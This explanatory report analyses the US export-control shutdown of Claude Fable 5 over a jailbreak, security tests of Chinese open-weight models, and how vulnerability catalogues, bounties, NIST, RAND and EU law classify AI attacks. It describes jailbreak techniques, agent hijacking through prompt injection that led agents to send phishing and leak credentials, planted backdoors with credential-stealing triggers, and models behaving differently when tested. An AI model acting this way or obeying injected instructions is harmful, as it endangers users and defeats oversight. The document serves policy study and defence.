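A jailbreak requires only access to the model and the right prompt, so "Fix this code" works the same way for a user in Ohio as for one in Moscow. The order as written would have left American users free to exploit the bypass, and a foreign attacker might have gained access with a stolen American account. The order also could not take back anything that users had obtained from Fable in its first three days.

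| Who tries the bypass | Does the order as written stop them? | Did the shutdown? | Does the new classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign national with their own account | Yes | Yes | In over 99% of cases |
| A foreign national with a stolen American account | Probably not | Yes | In over 99% of cases |
| A US citizen | No | Yes | In over 99% of cases |
| Anyone using another model that finds the same flaws | No | No | No |

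The order shut down Fable for everyone only because Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality. If the company had verified every customer's passport, it could have kept the model online for Americans without fixing the bypass. The administration's original demand, that Anthropic fix the bypass or withdraw the model, addressed the jailbreak much more directly than the order did.

The same mismatch causes a legal problem. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export law, since they are the technology itself, but customers of a hosted model never receive them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares using Fable to cloud computing, which the Commerce Department has treated as a service outside these rules. The department could argue that access is a release because users can distil the model. The essay's counterargument is that the deemed-export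 rule exempts a program's machine-readable form, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A company challenged the letter in court on June 23.

### The dispute over foreign access to Mythos

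The administration had considered export controls before anyone reported the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, describe a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, that the government had approved for access to Mythos. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

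A couple of weeks before the order, the administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this kind of access, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The NSA was also pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the order was partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic says officials did not mention this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

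An export control makes sense for that problem. Mythos has fewer safeguards, so its safety depends heavily on who can use it, and a licence lets the government examine each recipient. This motive would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose approved users gained little from a way around Fable's safeguards, and why Mythos, the less restricted model, came back first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the model would end up with the wrong people. The exemption applied to named organisations and, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, their foreign employees.

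The accounts of this motive rely largely on anonymous sources, but they fit the text of the order better than the jailbreak does.

### The government's case

There is a serious case for the order even as a response to the jailbreak. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little financial reason to exaggerate a flaw in Anthropic's product. Fable's safeguards restricted a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and officials could not rule out that a technique that exposed a little of those abilities would soon expose more. If they were wrong, they could restore access in a few weeks, whereas the damage from a stolen database or an attack on a power grid might take much longer to repair.

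Restricting foreign users first is also reasonable when time is short. Foreign intelligence services are among the most capable attackers, and American prosecutors have more trouble reaching people abroad. Removing foreign users reduces the danger during a repair even if some hostile Americans remain. Congress had not created a process for ordering a developer to withdraw a model, and export controls could take effect the same day. IAPP, citing Politico, reports that one official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". Amodei had argued that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, though with protections against arbitrary decisions.

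The order also gave the government leverage. Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Within 18 days the company had trained a classifier against a technique it considered minor. It had also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these promises extended work that Anthropic and the government had done together for nearly two years, but the pressure probably made the company move faster.

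The leverage argument is the stronger part of the government's case, because that leverage led to the repair of the failed safeguard. However, shutting down a company's main product would give the government leverage whether the flaw was trivial or grave, so the repair does not show that this flaw justified the shutdown.

### Objections and costs

Anthropic objected mainly to the standard, arguing that if one narrow jailbreak is enough to recall a model, no developer could release a new one, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials demanded guardrails nobody could bypass. Anthropic also pointed to its other protections, such as keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could find jailbreaks and stop people from using them.

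Critics doubted that the government would apply the standard to anyone else. Rozenshtein cites reports that it had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. The administration had already clashed with Anthropic over military use of its models, and Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was the real motive, according to CyberScoop. Sacks denied any connection to that dispute. According to S&P Global (2026), the export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House hearing in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. A formal review might have answered some of the doubts about motive.

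The shutdown also took the models away from people who were using them to repair software. Export rules had hindered this kind of work before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries, added controls on "intrusion software" whose wording accidentally covered vulnerability reports and emergency help for hacked organisations, and Moussouris spent years helping to negotiate exemptions. Rozenshtein points out that the Fable order barred foreign employees whom Anthropic might need to fix the problem, so the order could have hindered the fix as well.

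Foreign customers learned that they could lose an American model overnight. According to Lawfare, the Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free of the risk of export controls, and the US defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate". It is unclear how many customers will switch. Although a weakness in guardrails prompted the controls, customers who move to open-weight models will be using systems whose refusals anyone can remove.

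Moussouris had also predicted that the bypass "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. She was right that a fix would make the model less useful to them, since the new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often, but wrong if she meant that Anthropic could not block the technique. After the controls ended, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way.

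### A shared severity scale

Much of the argument between Anthropic and the government was about how serious the jailbreak was, and they had no agreed way to settle it. Security staff already have a common scoring system for ordinary software flaws, and on June 26, while Fable was still offline, CNAS proposed a similar approach for jailbreaks. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, and the NSA would receive reports, reproduce each attack, try it on other developers' models and assess the danger. They would also meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

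CNAS would judge a jailbreak by its universality, its depth (whether it works for one answer, a conversation or a long task), what it unlocks, and its diffusion (how many people can obtain or repeat it). Anthropic's draft scale, published after Fable's return, measures similar things under other names but does not score depth separately.

| Question | CNAS's term | Anthropic's term | The bypass in Amazon's report |
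|---|---|---|---|
| How general is it? | Universality | Breadth | Works on several flaws, but mainly for finding and fixing them |
| How much capability does it add? | Unlocks | Capability gain | Little or none, according to Anthropic's tests |
| How easily can someone repeat it? | Diffusion | Ease of weaponisation; discoverability | Very easily for patches, with manual work for test scripts |
| How long a task does it work for? | Depth | None | Unclear, since people did some of the steps |

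Anthropic adds up the scores and assigns a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level, for example if a developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but not lower it. A jailbreak that adds no capability gets level 0, so if Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's bypass belongs at or near the bottom of the scale.

If the NSA had evidence that Fable found flaws other models could not, the rating would be very different. Anyone can type "fix this code", and the phrase was in the news by June 15, so a real gain in capability would have been available to almost everyone. The disagreement therefore depends on whether Fable offered such a gain, which officials could have tested by giving the same code to several models. Anthropic reported a comparison like this in its statement on the day of the order and more detailed results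 on June 30. Under the CNAS proposal, government testers would have run the comparison themselves before choosing a response.

Measuring the capability a jailbreak adds against other available tools lets the least careful developer set the baseline for everyone. If one developer releases a powerful model with weak guardrails, jailbreaks that expose the same abilities in better-protected models will score zero. That score is accurate about how much each jailbreak adds, but government testers would also need to track how dangerous the abilities themselves are.

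CNAS recommends matching the response to the severity of the jailbreak. The options are patching the jailbreak, changing the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to people with verified identities, and shutting the model down completely. Officials could also help likely targets secure their own computers. CNAS did not rate the severity of the Amazon bypass, but based on the public facts, patching it while keeping Fable online would have been enough.

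The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 looked worse on at least one measure, because it worked at greater depth than anything described in Amazon's paper. Its diffusion was low, since a small government team held the technique. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the institute's finding influenced the order. With a shared scale, officials could have compared the two jailbreaks before deciding whether either justified taking Fable offline.

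## The dispute over DeepSeek and other Chinese open-weight models

After the shutdown of Claude Fable 5, some companies promoted open-weight models as an alternative that the US government could not shut off overnight. Most of the best ones come from China, and American officials have argued about their safety since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

DeepSeek is the name of a company, a family of models and an app. As CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) explains, people also use the name R1 for some smaller models made by training other models, such as Meta's Llama, on R1's answers. The warning that "DeepSeek is insecure" can therefore mean any of four things, each of which needs its own evidence: the company protects its servers badly, its app sends users' data to China, its models are easy to jailbreak or hijack, or their weights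 contain bias or hidden behavior.

### The company's servers and its users' data

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz checked which of DeepSeek's computers anyone could reach from the internet. Within minutes they found two open network ports that led to a database with no password. Anyone with a browser could run commands on it. One table held more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats in plain text. An intruder might also have been able to copy files from the server, though the researchers did not try. They told DeepSeek, which promptly secured the database.

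This was an infrastructure failure, like the exposed Ollama installations, and would have been just as serious at an American company. It reflects badly on DeepSeek's security at the time, but has no bearing on what is in the model's weights.

The concern about data in China is reasonable. The House Select Committee on the CCP reports in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) that the app sends users' data there. The provider of any hosted chatbot receives what users type and may have to hand it over. Rescorla notes that a US court ordered OpenAI to disclose more than 20 million chat logs in its litigation with the *New York Times*. With DeepSeek, the worry is that the Chinese government could demand the data, and a foreign user would have little prospect of challenging that demand.

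### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

The best evidence that DeepSeek's models were easy to manipulate comes from the US testing centre CAISI. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

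CAISI also tested agent hijacking, its term for prompt injection against a model that can use tools. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The ratio does not show how often agents were hijacked. It could mean 12% against 1%, or a much more alarming 96% against 8%.

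A company that lets a DeepSeek agent read its email should worry mainly about hijacking. Weak resistance to jailbreaks adds little to the danger of an open-weight model, because anyone can remove its refusals.

At least one newer Chinese model has done better. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI picked the most effective of 31 public attacks for each situation and hid it in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. Against a program that kept refining its attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. Its refusals were less consistent. It refused most openly malicious hacking questions but never refused in ten tasks that required it to develop an exploit.

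CAISI ran the closed American models with their developers' filters on and the Chinese models as bare weights on its own servers. This shows what a customer gets by downloading a Chinese model, but the comparison is a poor measure of how well each developer trained its model.

A low rate of harmful answers can be misleading. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they used a single reusable bypass.

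### Insecure code and political bias

CrowdStrike, a US security company, tested whether R1 wrote worse code when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. Its researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 settings, most of which described the customer, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. These details were irrelevant to the programming. The researchers sent each of the 6,050 prompts five times, which gave 30,250 answers per model, and had another language model judge how secure the code was. The judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy when compared with a person's ratings of 85 answers.

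R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt did not describe the customer. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) gives a rate of 16% for a Western open model. When R1 was told it was working on an industrial control system in Tibet, its rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though the absolute increase is about eight vulnerable programs per hundred.

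Uren suspects that CrowdStrike picked a particularly bad result, because it did not publish the rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. Each setting produced 250 answers. By a rough calculation, if R1's true rate were 19% in all 120 other settings and the answers were independent, there would still be about an 11% chance that at least one setting reached 27.2% by luck. However, CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code with several modifiers, such as mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and that pattern is harder to explain by chance. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

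In CrowdStrike's tests, R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a complete answer. CrowdStrike used the raw weights without DeepSeek's filters, so the refusals must come from the weights.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things. It might then behave worse more generally when a prompt mentions those groups, a side effect known as emergent misalignment. Uren reports that Congressman Darin LaHood nevertheless took CrowdStrike's research as proof that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security".

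Booz Allen, a consulting firm and major US government contractor, tested newer models in *What's in America's Code?* (2026). It compared four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) with one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government. The increase for Qwen3-Coder was about 130%, according to a summary by SimIS, also titled *What's in America's Code?* (2026).

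That is a larger effect than CrowdStrike found, but the study included only one American model, so it cannot show whether American models in general behave differently. In a July letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Tom Cotton (2026) cited Booz Allen for the claim that Chinese models write more vulnerable code "when the user is American". The published finding is narrower, since it concerns apparent government users and one of the four models did not show the effect.

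The evidence of political bias is stronger. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives as the American models. CAISI ran the models locally, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out, so the bias is in the weights and not just in the app. Bias can also vary by language. In a later CAISI test, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, so a buyer who tested it only in English would miss most of the bias.

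### The missing backdoor

None of these results shows a deliberate backdoor. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly demonstrated that a Chinese developer put one in a model it released. Cotton wrote only that backdoors "may be" present. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. The report has a classified annex, so Congress may have evidence that the public cannot judge.

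Planting a backdoor in a model does not take a large laboratory. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery made a backdoored model from a small open model, a public dataset and a rented processor. When the model encountered its trigger inside a coding tool, it handed over the project's credentials. The experiment makes the fear about Chinese weights more plausible, but it also shows that the attacker does not have to be Chinese or the model's original developer.

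### Three ways to use the same model

A customer can use DeepSeek's app, send requests to an American cloud company that runs the weights, or download the weights and run them privately. This choice affects the four concerns differently.

| Concern | DeepSeek's app | US cloud host | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor security on DeepSeek's servers | Remains | Gone, but the host's security matters | Gone, but the owner's security matters |
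| Users' data in China | Remains | Gone, if the host keeps requests on its own US servers | Gone, unless the model sends data out through its tools |
| Jailbreaks and hijacking | Remains, though DeepSeek can add filters | Remains, though the host can add filters | Remains, and the owner must supply any filters |
| Bias or hidden behavior in the weights | Remains, and DeepSeek can change the model at any time | Remains | Remains, but the owner can keep the copy fixed and test it |

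Moving to an American host means trusting a different company, which can also lose its customers' data, as Fireworks AI did.

Running a downloaded copy gives the customer the most control over data. The weights cannot contact DeepSeek by themselves, but an agent with internet access could send files out if an attacker hijacked it or its weights contained a backdoor like ProjectDiscovery's. Blocking unapproved outgoing connections would reduce this risk even if no one had found the backdoor.

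Another advantage of a local copy is that it stays the same. Rescorla points out that the operator of a hosted model can change its behavior at will, even for particular users. Someone with a local copy can test the exact weights they will use, though a malicious developer might have trained the model to behave normally in tests.

CrowdStrike recommends testing a coding model in the setting where staff will use it, since general benchmarks would not have revealed what it found in R1. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code Technical Appendix* adds that most companies run each test prompt only once before buying, although a model's answers vary. If a model writes vulnerable code for a certain prompt 27% of the time, a single test has a 73% chance of missing the flaw.

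### What governments have restricted

Australia, South Korea and Taiwan have banned DeepSeek from government devices, according to Uren, and LaHood sponsored a similar bill in the United States. Keeping the app off officials' phones addresses both the exposed servers and the data sent to China. But LaHood cited CrowdStrike's research, which concerned the weights, and officials could still encounter the same weights in software from another supplier.

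Taiwan's National Security Bureau also warned that five Chinese models could write code for attacking networks (The Hacker News, 2025). Banning the models from official devices doesn't prevent this, because attackers use their own computers.

Procurement rules can cover software as well as phones. In his letter, Cotton notes that the Pentagon already bars its agencies and contractors from using DeepSeek, and he asks for a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models. He points out that defense contractors write software with Cursor, whose coding agent is based on Kimi. A rule that names only DeepSeek does not cover that agent. A broader rule would keep any hijacking weaknesses or hidden behavior Kimi may have out of that work, even when the model runs on American servers.

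The Pentagon also has a list of Chinese military companies. Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) reports that the list grew to 188 names in June 2026, including Alibaba and Baidu, and that a ban on direct contracts took effect at the end of the month. The ban keeps the Pentagon from buying services that would give those companies its data. It is less effective at keeping out model weights, because a contractor can download Alibaba's Qwen models without a contract with Alibaba.

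*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals in Congress that would go further. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, would stop federal agencies from using models from "foreign entities of concern" or buying software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese developers, along with "derivative models" made by retraining, merging or distilling them. Neither had become law by mid-October.

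The rule on derivatives has some technical support. CrowdStrike found that a smaller Llama-based model trained on R1's answers had the same biases, often in a more extreme form. But the rule would be hard to enforce. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face alone, and a supplier may not know which model its own supplier used.

Private companies face no general ban. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four measures that officials considered in 2025 and then dropped. The Commerce Department discussed putting Chinese AI labs on its Entity List, which would effectively have cut off American access without a licence. It also drafted supply-chain rules against the labs' open models. Security officials considered publishing a warning. The White House considered an order allowing American companies to host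 Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.

The hosting order would have given cloud companies a reason to protect their servers and add filters against hijacking. But no host can guarantee that weights are free of backdoors, so a strict version might have amounted to a ban. The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived interest in such measures. However, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in August the White House left open models out of its voluntary AI framework. Zhou found in October that the US had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation.

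Some restrictions serve commercial aims instead. A Commerce Department programme to promote American AI exports requires companies to leave Chinese open-weight models out of their proposals, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). The exclusion may help American developers sell abroad, but it does not protect users in the United States from any of the four security problems.

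### Is a model's origin a fair test of its risk?

The argument for using origin as a test is that buyers can learn little from the weights, since current methods may miss a backdoor. Governments therefore have to consider who trained the model and who could pressure that company. CrowdStrike notes that Chinese AI providers must explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, which gives the state some knowledge of how the models work. Excluding a supplier without proof of sabotage is reasonable for a military system, where one hidden behavior could be disastrous.

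The House committee compares Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress received a warning about that equipment in 2012, but American phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and removing it later cost billions of dollars. Replacing a model after years of building on it could also be expensive, so the comparison is a useful warning about dependence. It applies less well to the risk of exposing data, because a company can run downloaded weights without giving the developer any access to its systems.

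A model's country of origin is a poor guide to the other risks. GLM-5.2 and R1-0528 both come from China, but performed very differently in CAISI's hijacking tests. American models can also show odd political behavior. Rescorla mentions that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at one point praised Musk effusively and brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. A trusted developer's name also doesn't protect a buyer who downloads a doctored copy. Markovic reports that Microsoft and Nvidia therefore advise companies to check a model's signature before testing its behavior.

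Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing all models for dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and keeping those that fail off the market. A safe Chinese model would be allowed, while a dangerous American one would not. But tests of dangerous abilities would not show whether a model writes worse code for government users, so regulators would have to add tests like Booz Allen's. A model with a well-hidden backdoor might still pass. The proposal is therefore more convincing for ordinary commercial use than for military use.

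Anthropic also opposed a blanket ban, and Amodei favoured controls based on a model's abilities and risk of misuse, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*. Such controls address what attackers could do with a model, not whether an honest customer can trust it.

The cost of excluding Chinese models depends on the alternatives. Coinbase's chief executive said the cryptocurrency company cut its AI spending nearly in half by using models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. An American company that must give them up may have to pay more or accept a weaker open model. In October, the American startup Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, for programming and agent tasks. If models like it become competitive, governments will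 be able to exclude Chinese models from sensitive work at less cost, but buyers will still have to test the replacements for hijacking and insecure code.

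## How vulnerability reports, standards and laws classify these attacks

When Wiz's researchers found DeepSeek's open database, they told the company, which secured it. Someone who finds a new jailbreak for DeepSeek's models has no such routine. The usual process for reporting flaws depends on a faulty product, a maker who can fix it and users who will install the fix. Some laws require reports of AI incidents, but mostly only after somebody has been hurt.

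### What counts as a vulnerability

Security staff track known flaws through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which the nonprofit MITRE maintains. Each flaw gets a number so that its discoverer, the software's maker and a hospital's IT department know they are discussing the same one. The catalogue defines a vulnerability as a problem in software, firmware, hardware or a service component that results from an exploitable weakness and has "a negative impact on the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of that component (given in Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*).

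The flaws that let OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face easily fit this definition. A prompt injection can fit it too. EchoLeak, a prompt injection that could make Microsoft's Copilot send out private data, is in the catalogue as CVE-2025-32711, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) lists several more for AI agents. A jailbreak is harder to classify because it doesn't expose the chatbot's own secrets, alter its files or disrupt its service.

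NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two tests for whether a model should get a CVE. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended job in a way that breaches security. The second is whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a CVE number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks nearly every attack fails both tests. Someone who copies a model by querying it, extracts its training data or jailbreaks it is using a model that computes its answers exactly as trained, and any model that accepts unlimited queries has the same weakness. The fix therefore belongs in the surrounding application, which can restrict access, watch for suspicious queries and filter answers. NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, which programmers fix in the website rather than the database.

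This rule works well for malicious code in model files. If loading a file runs an attacker's program, the fault lies in the loading software or the file format. A single fix there protects everyone, but assigning a separate number to each infected model would not.

The rule is less convincing for jailbreaks and prompt injection. David C's objection to the SQL comparison also applies here, because the application's programmer cannot fully fix the problem. Refusal training is also part of the weights, and one model's training may have a weakness that another's lacks. If the reusable bypass for Kimi K3.1 Pro fails on other models, it passes NVIDIA's second test, and a company choosing a model would want to know about it.

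NVIDIA makes one exception, for backdoors that an attacker planted through training data. The poisoned weights are a specific file with a reproducible defect, so a CVE could warn people who downloaded it. Even then, NVIDIA often prefers supply-chain measures such as checks on where the data came from.

Other security organisations already treat jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) is a formal vulnerability note, sponsored by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. It describes two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots with almost the same wording. In one, the user asked the model to imagine a scenario and then a second scenario inside it, where the guardrails no longer applied. This worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In the other, the user asked how the model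 should not answer a request, then switched back and forth between ordinary and forbidden questions.

The note fails NVIDIA's second test because neither jailbreak was specific to one model, but their breadth also made a shared notice useful. The center notified seven companies. It considered the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but thought their wide reach raised the risk. According to the note, affected companies changed their services, although it includes a statement only from DeepSeek. DeepSeek called the technique a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability. The note's entry for DeepSeek is "Not Affected" for the first jailbreak, but its main text lists DeepSeek among the affected services. This contradiction probably arose because the center and DeepSeek meant different things by "vulnerability".

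Cattell and colleagues would keep the CVE definition and add another category. They define a flaw as unexpected behavior that falls outside the purpose and limits the developer set for the model. Developers would publish each model's intent and scope, software would help verify reports, and an independent panel would settle disputes. A single bad answer would rarely count. For example, users expect a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is far less useful than a method for getting any message through.

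This would give jailbreaks a place in the records. However, a jailbreak, a backdoor and racial bias can all be flaws under the definition, so the label "flaw" doesn't indicate whether to add a filter or replace the model file. Developers could also describe a model's purpose narrowly to exclude embarrassing reports, which is one reason to let the scope expand to common uses they did not foresee. The provider of a closed model can also change it without announcing a new version, and afterwards nobody outside the company can reproduce the problem.

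### What bug bounties accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. It found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, 40% ran a bug bounty, and only 18% (48 companies) mentioned AI problems in their policies. Among companies that make models, 48% mentioned AI and only 8% had no channel.

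Piao and colleagues then counted how often policies accepted or rejected each kind of AI report.

| Kind of report | Attack surface | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | Infrastructure | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation failures | Infrastructure | 8 | 0 |
| Data poisoning | Weights and supply chain | 6 | 1 |
| Other supply-chain problems | Weights and supply chain | 4 | 1 |
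| Copying a model through its answers | Behavior | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | Behavior | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaks | Behavior | 3 | 8 |

Only 11 policies took a position on jailbreaks, which is too few for precise rates. But the difference between jailbreaks and the other rows is large, and it corresponds to who is harmed. A leaked database, a copied model or a hijacked assistant hurts the company or its customers. Google says it rejects jailbreaks because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That is true of the computer system, but it leaves out anyone the user plans to harm with the answer.

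Google also thinks a complete fix may be infeasible, which is a better reason for excluding jailbreaks. A company that paid for every new jailbreak might have to keep paying indefinitely. Other companies exclude AI reports because they cannot reproduce the behavior consistently or because they see no measurable effect on security.

Some companies exclude a problem from their main bounty but address it elsewhere. Google has a separate programme for abuse risks that it considers inherent to a product's features, and another programme in the study concentrates on universal jailbreaks. Of the 33 bounties that published their rewards for AI reports, 20 paid the same as for ordinary flaws, nine paid more and four paid less.

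Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public AI incidents. Most of the incidents involved harmful content, while the companies mainly wanted reports of technical weaknesses. Part of this gap may exist because the database relies on submissions from journalists, researchers and users, who can see an offensive answer more easily than a stolen access key.

### Classifications by NIST and RAND

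*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks by the type of AI, the stage of the model's life, and the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For generative AI, it adds "misuse enablement" to the usual goals of disrupting a system, corrupting its output or extracting private data. Misuse enablement means getting round the restrictions a system's owner has placed on its use. This category covers jailbreaks, and the CVE definition has no equivalent.

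The taxonomy also distinguishes direct prompting, where the attacker prompts the model directly, from indirect prompt injection. It treats poisoned training data separately from both. It does not cover stolen passwords and exposed databases, which are not attacks on machine learning. A company that used it as a complete list of risks would miss most of the break-ins at AI developer platforms in October 2026.

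Terms can change even within one agency. When NIST introduced the previous edition in January 2024, it described an "abuse attack" as planting false information in a source, such as a web page, that an AI then absorbs. A company using that definition and one using Google's could both report a rise in "abuse" and mean different things.

In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues at RAND (2026) examine a generative AI system one component at a time, from the training data and the splitting of text into tokens to the model's layers and user interfaces. They identify 31 classes of vulnerability. They judge that training data presents the greatest overall risk, because the effects of poisoned data can persist through every later use of the model. The interfaces are most exposed to attackers.

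Sorting attacks by component helps an engineer decide where to put a control. It is less helpful for deciding whom to investigate, because a user's jailbreak and an outsider's hidden instruction both arrive in the context window, the text a model reads before answering. RAND's main recommendation groups training data, context windows and retrieval systems as "data layers". All three take in untrusted text, but a developer can delete a bad document from a retrieval system in minutes and may have to retrain a model that learned from it.

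Alhajjar and colleagues agree with NVIDIA that many of these weaknesses come from how machine learning works and that no ordinary update will remove them. But they draw the opposite conclusion about whether to catalogue them, and want clear criteria for adding AI weaknesses to existing vulnerability systems. The disagreement is partly about what a catalogue is for. Entries without patches are clutter if the only purpose is to help people find the right patch to install. But an entry for a weakness that nobody can fully repair may be among the most useful if the catalogue is also meant to help buyers decide what an AI system should be allowed to do.

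### European rules

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and another for general-purpose models. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities, whether or not anyone has been harmed. It lists data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality, so it covers all three attack surfaces to some degree.

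Its wording fits outsiders better than users. A customer with a valid account who jailbreaks a system is arguably neither unauthorised nor a third party. An ordinary chatbot is also not usually a high-risk system, and the high-risk requirements do not apply yet. Pustozerova and colleagues report that amendments have postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

Since August 2, 2026, Article 73 has required providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The Act does not list model theft as one. It defines serious incidents by their results: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

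The European Commission reads the term more broadly for the most powerful general-purpose models. Its guidelines also count "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. Under this interpretation, a developer would have to report a serious theft of weights even if no one had yet used them to hurt people. The guidelines are not binding, but a developer who ignores them takes a risk, because the Commission alone enforces these rules and plans to follow them.

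The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, separates the attack surfaces more clearly than the Act does. The security commitment in its safety and security chapter covers "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". A separate commitment requires safety measures to withstand jailbreaks and retraining, and a company has to meet each commitment on its own terms. The code also requires a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

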